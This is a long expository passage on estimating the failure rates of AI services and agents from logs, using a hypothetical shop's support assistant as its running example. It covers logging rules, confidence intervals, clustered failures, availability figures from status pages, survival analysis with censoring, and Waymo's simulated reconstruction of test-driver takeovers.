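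Services with a retention period delete records once they reach a certain age. If the shop kept transcripts for 30 days, at the end of day 100 it would have only the transcripts from days 71 to 100, all from the new model. It might still have the old model's failure totals, but nobody could check the labels behind them with a better checker or look up the conversation behind a late complaint.

The EU's AI Act will set minimum logging requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a shop's support assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, the organisation using the system. Providers must keep the logs they control for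 at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty (Springlex, 2024).

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, sets two starting dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification;
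- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

The rules cover a system already on the market by its starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Commission may also limit some requirements for AI in products, including logging requirements, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

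A log can meet the legal minimum and still lack the data needed to estimate a failure rate. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires a record of when each use started and ended, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An analyst could use these records to look for false matches but not missed ones, because the minimum doesn't include inputs that produced no match.

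### Outcomes outside the log

Sometimes the log is complete but the evidence of failure is elsewhere. For example, the shop's assistant might correctly tell a customer that a refund is on its way, and then the payment fails. The checker passes the transcript because it looks sound, and only the payment company's records show that the customer never got the money. Matching conversations to payments by order number would find these cases. Phone complaints are harder to match, especially if the call centre doesn't note that the customer had used the assistant.

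Logs cannot record what would have happened if a system had acted differently. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad follows, the log cannot show whether braking was necessary. An analyst who counts every safe outcome as a correct decision will miss the needless interventions and get a failure rate that is too low. The analyst can instead simulate what would have happened without the braking, but the answer then depends partly on the simulation.

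### Failures without a type

Salako and Muhammad use the same monitor to study logs that record failures but not their type. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly, a false positive, or by missing a danger, a false negative. If these errors have probabilities P and Q on any one decision, the probability of failure is P + Q. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, with two false positives and two false negatives, so the failure rate is 4 in 50,000, or 0.008%. A log that recorded only "four failures" would give the same rate, but it would be consistent with five combinations of errors, from four false positives to four false negatives.

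The loss of detail also changes what an assessor can infer. Suppose the log holds n decisions, with k₁ false positives and k₂ false negatives, k failures in all. Leaving aside constant factors, the probability of each kind of record for given values of P and Q is

detailed log: P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

coarse log: (P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k).

The coarse version depends only on the sum of P and Q, so the log provides no evidence about how the failures divide between the two types.

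Salako and Muhammad compare the two logs using conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a full set of beliefs about P and Q, called a prior, and updates it with evidence. In the conservative method, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend, then takes the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. In the paper's scenarios, which are separate from the 50,000-decision log, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and aims to reach 95% confidence that P + Q is below a stated limit.

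Until the monitor fails, both kinds of log require the same number of correct decisions. After one failure, the results differ sharply. Suppose an assessor is sure that the monitor is imperfect but cannot rule out that one type of failure never happens. With the coarse log, a long enough run of further successes brings confidence back to 95%, but with the detailed log, confidence falls to zero and never recovers. If the assessor can also justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, confidence can recover with the detailed log, though sometimes very slowly. In one case, after a failure that follows about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as the coarse log appears to require.

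Confidence falls to zero because the assessor's beliefs are compatible with a prior in which a good monitor never intervenes needlessly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good monitor never produces a false positive (a needless intervention) and produces a false negative once in a million decisions, while a bad one makes each error once in a thousand. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the monitor is good. If the log then shows a false positive, the monitor must be bad, and no later success can change that. If the log shows only "a failure", a good monitor could have caused it, so the odds drop to about 1 to 220 instead of zero. Each further success raises the odds by about 0.2%, and after some 4,200 successes the assessor is 95% confident that the monitor is good.

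An assessor who has only the coarse log can be overconfident even after choosing the least favourable prior. The method guarantees the most cautious conclusion only for a given body of evidence and statistical model, and here the evidence omits the type of failure. For any one prior, the confidence calculated from the coarse log is a weighted average of the confidence for each possible split between the types, so it can be much higher than one of those splits would justify. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible split and report the lowest result. For two failures, the possible splits are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

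The case in which confidence never recovers depends on an extreme prior, and many assessors could rule it out with evidence that similar monitors make both kinds of error. The thousandfold difference doesn't depend on that prior, but it comes from a target far stricter than anyone would set for a support assistant. The analysis also assumes that the failure labels are correct and that decisions are independent, but successive decisions on the same drive are not independent. A similar problem can arise when a log omits the driving conditions. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison by Popov in which a conservative analysis that ignored a car's operating modes sometimes gave more optimistic results than one that included them.

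## Failure rates and their patterns over time

Suppose the shop's estimate is exactly right and its log holds 250 failures in 200,000 conversations, or 1.25 per 1,000. (Mistakes by the checker would add to the uncertainty calculated below.) If the same assistant handled another 200,000 conversations with similar customers, the count would probably differ. The shop therefore needs an interval around its failure rate to show how far chance could have moved it.

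### From a count to an interval

The binomial model treats each demand as a coin toss with the same small probability of failure, p. If one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, the probability of exactly k failures in N demands is

P(k) = [N! / (k! × (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

The expected number of failures is Np. The variance, a measure of how much the count would differ between such logs, is Np(1 − p).

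The Poisson model suits exposure in hours or miles, where there is no fixed number of tosses. If failures occur independently at a rate λ over an exposure E, the probability of k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λE) × (λE)^k / k!

and the expected count and the variance both equal λE. The two models almost coincide when failures are rare. For the shop's log, the variance is 249.7 under the binomial model and 250 under the Poisson.

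The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 15.8 failures, or 6% of the count. Dividing and multiplying the estimated rate by e^(1.96/√k) gives an approximate 95% interval. With k = 250 failures, this factor is 1.13, so the interval runs from about 1.10 to 1.41 failures per 1,000 conversations. If the model's assumptions hold, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

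The relative width of the interval depends on the number of failures, so having many conversations doesn't make up for having few failures. With 25 failures in 20,000 conversations, the estimated rate would still be 1.25 per 1,000, but the interval would run from 0.84 to 1.85.

Both models assume a constant failure rate and independent failures. Differences in failure rate between kinds of conversation have little effect on the models' accuracy on their own. The shop's refund conversations fail 1% of the time and its routine ones 0.079%, but if the share of each kind stays fixed, the variance is 248.9, almost the same as before. Failures that occur together are a much bigger problem.

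### Why failures cluster

One failure can make others more likely. A customer with an unusual order may ask about it in five conversations and get the same wrong answer each time. A bug affects every conversation that triggers it until someone fixes it, and an outage can stop hundreds of conversations at once.

In two studies of incidents at Microsoft, the cause was often something that many requests share. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. It traced about 60% to the inference engine, the software that executes the model, mostly because requests timed out or resources ran out. Infrastructure, such as faulty machines, accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operational problems for 4%. About 96% of the incidents each affected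 only one endpoint (an address at which customers reach a model), so customers of that endpoint tended to have failures together while others noticed nothing.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the severe ones, configuration 24.5% and bugs in code 21.5%, while customers' misuse and operators' errors caused the rest. These figures don't contradict the 60% for inference engines, because the two studies categorized causes differently. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned invalid output without an error. People, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. A fault that monitors miss has more time to cause failures, which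 makes the clusters larger.

A failure rate cannot be calculated from either study because neither reports how many requests the services handled. Because of company policy, Chen and colleagues also published incident numbers only in normalised form.

The dispersion factor is how many times larger the variance of the count is with clustering than without it. Suppose the shop's 250 failures came in batches of four, each batch with a separate cause. The log would then contain only about 62 independent events, and the variance of the number of batches would be about 62.5. Because each batch adds four failures, the variance of the number of failures would be 4² × 62.5 = 1,000. The Poisson variance is 250, so the dispersion factor is 4.

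The standard deviation grows with the square root of the dispersion factor, so a factor of 4 doubles it. The estimated rate is still 1.25 failures per 1,000 conversations, but the 95% interval is twice as wide as before, running from about 0.98 to 1.60.

If batches vary in size and arrive independently, the dispersion factor is roughly the sum of the squared batch sizes divided by the total number of failures, so large batches weigh heavily. If one outage caused 30 of the 250 failures and the other 220 were unrelated, the factor would be (220 + 30²) / 250, or about 4.5.

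The shop usually won't know which failures share a cause, but it can estimate the factor from how unevenly they are spread over time. Suppose it divides the log into ten blocks of 20,000 conversations and counts 18, 31, 43, 27, 19, 12, 14, 21, 36 and 29 failures. A constant rate implies 25 per block, and if failures were independent, about 95% of blocks would have between 15 and 35. Four of the ten fall outside that range. The usual estimate of the dispersion factor is

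φ = [sum of (observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of blocks − number of fitted quantities).

The sum is 35.7. The shop has ten blocks and has fitted one quantity, the overall rate, so φ = 35.7 / 9, or about 4. Ten blocks give only a rough estimate, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13. The length of the blocks also matters, because if a bug lasts two weeks, daily counts can look only slightly uneven even though the failures are strongly linked.

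Independent incidents can also occur in streaks. Anthropic (2026) listed at least one incident on its status page for every day from August 12 to 20, none for the next three days, and three on August 24. The daily counts for the 14 days to August 25 have a dispersion factor of about 0.9, no more than independent incidents would produce, though two weeks of data is too little to establish whether incidents cluster. Failed requests may be heavily clustered even when incidents are not, since one incident can cause thousands of them.

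Sometimes one failure triggers another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a driverless car's perception software in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. A statistical model gave each module its own baseline error rate, plus an increase after errors in other modules. It fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent. Agents built on the same AI model also tend to fail together. Two agents that each fail on one task in 100 would both fail on one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but the real figure could be close to one in 100.

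### When the rate changes

A single rate for the whole log hides any improvement or decline. Poisson regression estimates the change while allowing for different amounts of use in each period:

log(expected failures in period t) = log(exposure in period t) + α + βt.

Here α sets the starting rate, and e^β is the factor by which the rate changes from one period to the next. If β is −0.05, the rate falls by about 5% per period. The exposure term prevents a busy sale week from looking like a decline in quality just because more conversations produced more failures.

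The model can include other terms, such as one for weekends. Without a weekend term, comparing whole weeks would still be fair, but a log that began on a Monday and ended on a Sunday might show a false improvement in its last few days. The shop's 100 days contain 14 full weeks, which is enough to estimate a weekly cycle but not to separate a yearly cycle, such as a rush of returns after Christmas, from a lasting trend.

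Results can also be autocorrelated, meaning that one period's result helps predict the next. For example, a bug that lasts into a second week can raise the failure rate in both weeks. In the ten invented blocks, the correlation between neighbouring deviations from 25 is about 0.4, though chance could easily produce that in so short a series. If the correlation were real, it would widen the interval for the overall rate by nearly half, on top of the widening for dispersion. Multiplying the variance by φ does not correct for this, because it still treats the blocks as independent.

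When engineers remove faults, the failure rate should fall, which is known as reliability growth. Improvement usually slows, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The Musa–Okumoto model, a common growth curve, represents this as

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt),

where λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ controls how much each failure, and the repair that follows it, reduces the rate. With λ₀ at 10 failures a week and θ at 0.02, the rate falls to 5 after 5 weeks. Halving it again takes another 10 weeks.

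Such a curve assumes that engineers repair faults and introduce few new ones. An analyst should check this assumption, because an incident can end while its underlying fault remains and can cause another. In the severe Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, engineers restored service with a code fix in only 7.6% of cases, and 19.7% of the incidents resolved themselves. In 48% of the Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, engineers took no action beyond monitoring.

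### Did the driverless cars improve?

Pan and colleagues applied Poisson regression to the 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted each company's monthly disengagements, used its mileage as the exposure, and estimated a separate trend and dispersion factor for each company. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors, corrected for dispersion.

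| Company | Estimated monthly change in rate | 95% interval | Dispersion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.12 |

Without the correction, Waymo's interval would run from −4.2% to +0.1%, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. The dispersion factor of 2.03 raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016, and the wider interval is compatible with either a slight worsening or a steady improvement. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's data justified further monitoring but not a report of progress. Cruise and Pony AI did improve on this measure. A decline of 7% a month would reduce Cruise's rate by 58% in a year.

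The correction widens the intervals without explaining the extra variation, which could come from changes in the fleet or the routes. Combining the data from all of a company's cars also hides differences between vehicles. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Min and colleagues, who modelled individual vehicles and also found reliability growth for some manufacturers. Zoox's short record makes its flat trend particularly uncertain. The data are historical, so they can illustrate the method but don't show how these companies' cars have performed since.

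### Errors across 80 days of updates

A more recent record comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the inference engine Alibaba uses to run about 100 models. The paper covers one service in one cluster of machines over about 80 days, during which engineers repeatedly installed new versions. Daily requests grew while the share that ended in an error fell, and on nearly all the later days that share was below 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

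Because the failure rate is a share of requests, growing use alone can't explain the decline. Errors linked to known bugs fell sharply on the day engineers installed some of the updates, which is evidence that the fixes worked. But the updates also changed performance and diagnostic logging, and other conditions may have changed over the 80 days. Guo and colleagues built the engine, and they report on only one cluster of a much larger system.

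They also classify the failed requests. In 40.9% of them, part of the system couldn't find or reach a worker (a program that runs the model), lost its connection, or waited too long for a reply. Execution errors and missed deadlines accounted for 34.6%, and shortages of memory or other resources for 19.4%. Most of the rest arose while the system was loading or transferring stored results.

None of these categories covers silent failures. The engine has optional monitors that detect repeated text and agents stuck in a loop of tool calls, but they would miss an answer that misstates a refund policy. The error rate is therefore good evidence only about whether the service responded.

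If an agent makes 100 requests per task and errors are independent, an error rate of 0.01% per request would affect about 1% of tasks. Automatic retries would reduce that figure, while a shared outage would concentrate the errors in fewer tasks.

### Measuring outages

Engineers describe outages with availability, the share of time a service is up, and with two averages. Mean time between failures is the average time from the start of one failure to the start of the next. Mean time to resolve is the average time from the start of a failure to its end. If the shop's assistant had four complete outages in 100 days, lasting six hours in total, its mean time between failures would be about 25 days, its mean time to resolve would be 1.5 hours, and its availability would be 2,394 out of 2,400 hours, or 99.75%.

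Partial outages complicate the calculation. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, follow the convention that OpenAI uses, which counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of full outage:

availability on a day = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) / 1,440.

An hour of major outage lowers the day's availability to 95.8%, and an hour of partial outage lowers it to 98.75%, whether the partial outage affected 2% of users or 40%.

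Chu and colleagues collected the public outage histories and 542 incident reports for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The outage data cover 11 to 43 months per service and end on August 31, 2024.

| Service | Mean time between failures (days) | Median time between failures (days) | Mean time to resolve (hours) | Mean availability |
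|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 5.64 | 1.99 | 2.56 | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 4.01 | 2.04 | 3.64 | 99.66% |
| DALL·E | 18.24 | 4.63 | 3.03 | 99.78% |
| OpenAI Playground | 39.93 | 16.80 | 2.95 | 99.94% |
| Anthropic API | 5.22 | 2.09 | 2.81 | 99.92% |
| Claude | 4.79 | 1.74 | 3.16 | 99.84% |
| Anthropic Console | 5.73 | 1.90 | 2.05 | 99.89% |
| Character.AI | 8.74 | 3.94 | 3.95 | 99.59% |

Availability can't be calculated here from the length and frequency of incidents, as it could for the shop. If every incident were a complete outage, one lasting 3.64 hours every 4.01 days would make ChatGPT available 96.2% of the time. The published figure is higher, at 99.66%, because many incidents affected only some users or caused no recorded outage.

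The gaps between incidents are also very uneven. If incidents arrived independently at a constant rate, the median gap would be about 69% of the mean. For these eight services it is between 25% and 51%, so either incidents clustered or their rate changed over the period. The choice of average also changes the ranking. Chu and colleagues use the median and conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, but Claude had the longer mean gap.

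OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents at all three companies peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. People probably use the services more at those times, so without request counts nobody can tell whether each request was also more likely to fail. Chu and colleagues also found autocorrelation in monthly incident counts. OpenAI's counts were correlated with those of up to three months earlier, and Anthropic's with those of the month before.

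Services from the same company often failed together. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 58% of OpenAI's affected only one. The OpenAI figure may be out of date. The Next Web (2026) reported that elevated errors hit OpenAI's APIs, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex at once on July 25, 2026, in the company's fourth disruption in four days.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different companies' outages and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. Their data leave some doubt, because ChatGPT had an outage on 24% of the days when Claude did (7 of 29), compared with 11% of all days. But the numbers are small, and both services fail mostly on weekdays, which would produce some overlap even without a shared fault.

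Only about 6% of the incident reports included a postmortem, a later account of the cause. For the rest, outsiders mostly can't tell whether two incidents had the same cause or whether engineers removed the fault.

### Why status pages compare providers poorly

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish availability over roughly 90 days. The figures below are from OpenAI (2026) for the period ending in March, Anthropic (2026) for June 10, Anthropic's later status page for August 26, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* for September 4.

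| Period ending | claude.ai | Claude API | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | – | – | 99.91% | 99.99% |
| June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% | – | – |
| August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% | – | – |
| September 4, 2026 | 99.40% | 99.50% | 99.64% | 99.94% |

Over 90 days, 98.82% availability means about 25 hours of weighted outage, and 99.40% means about 13. The improvement at claude.ai between June and September is large enough for users to notice. The periods in the last two rows share 81 days, so those rows are not separate evidence of the improvement.

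Comparing the two companies is harder because each decides what counts as an outage and how severe it was. OpenAI warns that its figures average over all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. The list of components can also change. By November 17, Anthropic (2026) was listing the versions of Claude on other companies' cloud platforms separately, which it had not done in August.

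Status pages rarely show how many requests failed. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI listed the affected components but not the share of requests that failed or the number of customers involved, according to BTW Media. A fault that stops 5% of requests for an hour may look the same on such a page as one that stops 60%.

Posting times can give the wrong duration for an outage. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) states that an incident on June 18 affected users from 06:55 to 07:40 UTC. The company posted the first notice at 07:41 and marked the incident resolved at 08:19. An analyst who used the posting times would record a 38-minute outage that began after the actual 45-minute outage had ended.

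How long a company leaves an incident open can even reverse a reliability ranking. The tracking site Pingoru counts the hours in which a status page shows any open incident, however minor. For July 2026, its *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) reports 8% of hours for claude.ai, and its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) reports 40% for OpenAI's API. But the companies' own figures for the 90 days to September 4, which include July, show higher availability for OpenAI's APIs than for claude.ai.

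Users' reports don't depend on the companies' judgement, but they can increase simply because a service gains users. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counts a "high-signal disruption day" when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives Ookla's US totals for four AI services, which rose from 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for 2. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, Claude's threshold would be low, and growth in its user numbers alone could push later days over it. ChatGPT, with a median of over 1,000 reports a day, would need more than 10,000 in a day to reach its threshold.

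Daily or quarterly totals also don't show whether two services are down at the same time, which matters to a customer who keeps one as a backup. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently at their September rates, they would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days. On September 3, 2026, incidents at the two companies overlapped for 78 minutes, though these may not have been complete outages. Some reports blamed a shared cloud provider, but Notebookcheck found no public record supporting this.

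A customer can compare services fairly by sending each one the same simple request every minute and logging the results. Over 90 days, this gives 129,600 requests per service, with failure defined the same way for all of them. The results would apply to that customer's location, subscription and type of request. Failures would still come in long runs during outages, so 700 failed requests might represent only a dozen independent events, and the interval around the failure rate would need to be wider to reflect this.

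## Runs that ended before a failure could be seen

An agent may work on a single job for many hours, and its operator will want to know how long such jobs usually run before failing. Many jobs end for another reason before a failure occurs, which statisticians call censoring. If a customer cancels a job after 20 hours, the log shows that the agent ran for 20 hours without failing, but not when it would have failed.

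Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, a paper on predicting vehicle breakdowns, distinguish three kinds of censoring. All three can occur at the shop:

- **Right censoring:** the failure had not happened when observation ended. An agent is still updating the shop's catalogue without trouble when the log stops on day 100.
- **Left censoring:** the failure happened before observation began. Engineers first test the assistant's answer about gift cards on day 20 and find that it is already wrong.
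- **Interval censoring:** the failure happened between two checks. A nightly test passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, so the fault appeared at some point in the 24 hours between them.

Delayed entry is a separate problem. Suppose the shop starts monitoring its agents when some jobs have already been running for 30 hours. Similar jobs that failed sooner never appear in the records, so counting the surviving jobs' first 30 hours as failure-free running time would make the agents look more reliable than they are. The analyst should count each of these jobs only from hour 30 onward.

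### Survival, hazard and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

If T is the running time at which a job fails, the survival function is the probability that the job lasts longer than t:

S(t) = P(T > t).

The hazard is the risk of failing now for a job that has not failed yet. With time divided into hours, hₜ is the probability that a job fails in hour t if it got through all the earlier ones. To last t hours, a job must get through each hour in turn, so

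S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, estimates each of these factors from the jobs still running at the time. Suppose n jobs are running just before a given moment and d of them fail at that moment. If each had the same hazard h, the probability of this result would be proportional to h^d × (1 − h)^(n − d), which is highest when h = d/n. At times when no job fails, the estimated hazard is zero. Survival is therefore the product, over all failure times up to t, of

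1 − (jobs that failed) / (jobs running just before).

A job that stops without failing counts among the running jobs only until it stops. This method uses the job's failure-free hours without requiring a guess about when it would have failed.

Suppose six agent jobs start. Three fail, at 10, 30 and 50 hours, and three stop without failure, at 20, 40 and 60 hours.

| Hours | Event | Jobs running just before | Factor | Estimated survival |
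|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Failure | 6 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 20 | Stop | 5 | – | 0.833 |
| 30 | Failure | 4 | 3/4 | 0.625 |
| 40 | Stop | 3 | – | 0.625 |
| 50 | Failure | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3125 |
| 60 | Stop | 1 | – | 0.3125 |

Six jobs give only a rough estimate. A standard 95% interval for survival at 50 hours runs from about 1% to 73%. The curve also has to end at 60 hours. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) explains that the data contain no information about survival after a certain time if every observation ends before it.

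Simpler averages can be badly wrong. The three failed jobs lasted 30 hours on average, but that figure ignores the jobs that ran for 20, 40 and 60 hours without failing. Dividing the total running time by the number of failures gives 210 / 3 = 70 hours. This is the mean time to failure only if the hazard is constant, which would mean that each job stopped before failing would have run for another 70 hours on average. No job in the log ran for 70 hours. The average running time within the first 60 hours does not depend on a constant hazard. It equals the area under the survival curve up to 60 hours, which is about 42 hours.

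### Unfinished runs that analysts drop or mislabel

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) uses data from 120 software projects to measure how leaving out unfinished cases changes an analysis of when lines of code are removed. About three-quarters of the sampled lines had not been removed when observation ended. Six of 15 features had a significant effect in a Cox model fitted to all the lines, a standard regression that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the rate at which remaining lines are removed. Only one was significant in an ordinary regression on the removed lines alone. In that regression, one type of line also appeared to last 77% longer, though not significantly, whereas in the Cox model such lines were removed sooner. The removed lines are a biased sample, because a line written shortly before the end of the record can be among them only if it was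 removed quickly.

Counting unfinished runs as failures is also a mistake. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares programming agents that had 20 minutes for each task. An earlier version counted every run that hit the limit as a failure, but of 81 such runs, 22 had produced code that passed the tests. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyzes chat histories donated by 36 students and treats the last message in each as the moment the student stopped using ChatGPT. The paper acknowledges that this would miscount any student who kept using it after donating.

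When the end of the log is the only cause of censoring, analysts can prevent such errors by counting only cases that the log covers for the full period being measured. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) examines how soon people do something else on the web after using an AI system. Its one-hour figure includes only sessions that ended at least an hour before the data did, and about half of those were followed by other web activity within an hour.

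The shop could use the same rule for late complaints. To find the share of conversations that lead to a complaint within 14 days, it would include only conversations from days 1 to 86. Otherwise, the latest conversations, all handled by the new model, would have had less time to lead to complaints, and the new model would look better than it is.

### Whether the hazard is constant

Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard roughly explains how AI agents perform on tests by the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 32% as long as its half-life.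 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, which are about 25% as long. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such success curves cannot establish a falling hazard, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 10% chance of failing in each hour, and the other half have a 1% chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5% per hour. After 20 hours, most of the difficult tasks have failed, and the average hazard for the remaining tasks is about 2.2% per hour, although no individual task has become less likely to fail.

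Running the same task more than once can help separate the two explanations. If every task has its own constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on the same one-hour task as once on a two-hour task, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If two successes on the shorter task are more likely than one on the longer task, the hazard is probably rising. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling average hazard for five leading models. In another release, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. The apparent rise could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty, and the test assumes that repeated runs are independent. Service logs seldom contain repeated runs of the same job, so a falling hazard in a log is weak evidence that jobs become safer as they go on.

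### When the reason for stopping is related to failure

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that the jobs that stopped would have failed at the same rate as those that kept running. This is reasonable if the log ends on a fixed date, or if maintenance stops every job on a server. It is wrong if users leave because the answers are getting worse, if operators stop jobs that look risky, or if a safeguard ends a job by blocking a dangerous action. In these cases the jobs closest to failure drop out, and the survival curve is too high. The curve can also be too low, for instance if customers with easy problems finish early and leave only the difficult conversations running. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and the stopping times alone cannot show whether it has happened.

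*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 programming-agent sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was a user ending the session before the agent had produced anything useful. An analyst who treated these early endings as unrelated to failure would miss some of the agents' worst sessions.

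Some abandoned sessions may be missing from the data. The average success rating, assigned by a language model, was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 65.9 if missing abandoned sessions, all rated zero, made up 10% of the total, and 51.2 if they made up 30%.

When the reasons for stopping are unknown, the analyst can calculate survival under the two most extreme assumptions. At 45 hours, two of the six jobs were still running, two had failed, and two had stopped without failing, at 20 and 40 hours. If both stopped jobs would have failed immediately after they stopped, survival at 45 hours is 2/6, or 33%. If both would have lasted beyond 45 hours, it is 4/6, or 67%.

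The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 62.5% is close to the upper limit. It implies a 75% chance that the job stopped at 20 hours would have reached 45 hours, because three of the four jobs running just before 30 hours ran past 30 hours. It implies a 100% chance for the job stopped at 40 hours, because no job failed between 40 and 45 hours. If an operator stopped both jobs because they were behaving strangely, these chances are too high.

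Knowing why a job stopped can narrow the range. If the job at 40 hours stopped for planned maintenance, the analyst can keep the Kaplan–Meier assumption for it and apply the extremes only to the job at 20 hours. Survival at 45 hours is then between 50% and 67%.

The mean time to failure has no upper limit without further assumptions, because a stopped job might have run indefinitely. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025), a paper on medical data, handles a similar problem by having experts set a maximum for how much longer patients could be expected to survive after leaving a study. If the shop's engineers could defend a maximum of 30 further hours for each stopped job, the mean for the six jobs would lie between 35 and 50 hours, below the 70-hour figure.

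### What an intervention hides

After an intervention, such as braking by the safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied, the analyst can't see whether a failure would have happened without it and has to reconstruct that outcome.

The developer of Waymo's driverless cars did this for takeovers by its test drivers. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover about 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator who could take control. They reconstructed each takeover in stages:

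1. They started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, using the software version that had been running at the time, and let the software continue driving.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
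4. If the two still touched, they counted a simulated contact and estimated how severe it would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what a car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never had to brake, so a simulation in which the car keeps slowing but that driver's recorded movement is replayed could produce a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

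More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 real ones, raising the rate from about 3 to about 8 per million miles. Counting only real contacts would have credited the software with avoiding collisions that its operators may have prevented.

The count of 29 simulated collisions depends on Waymo's models. Each simulation covers only a few seconds and gives the other road user one fixed response, although real people vary in how quickly they react. If the modelled drivers react faster than real ones, the simulations will miss some collisions. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". The figures are also too old to describe Waymo's current cars.

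Nobody can check such a reconstruction directly, because each real drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore tests AI predictions of alternative outcomes inside a driving simulator, where the same scene can run several times with only the car's action changed. The other vehicle in each scene follows a fixed script, so the benchmark leaves out the human reactions that Waymo had to model.

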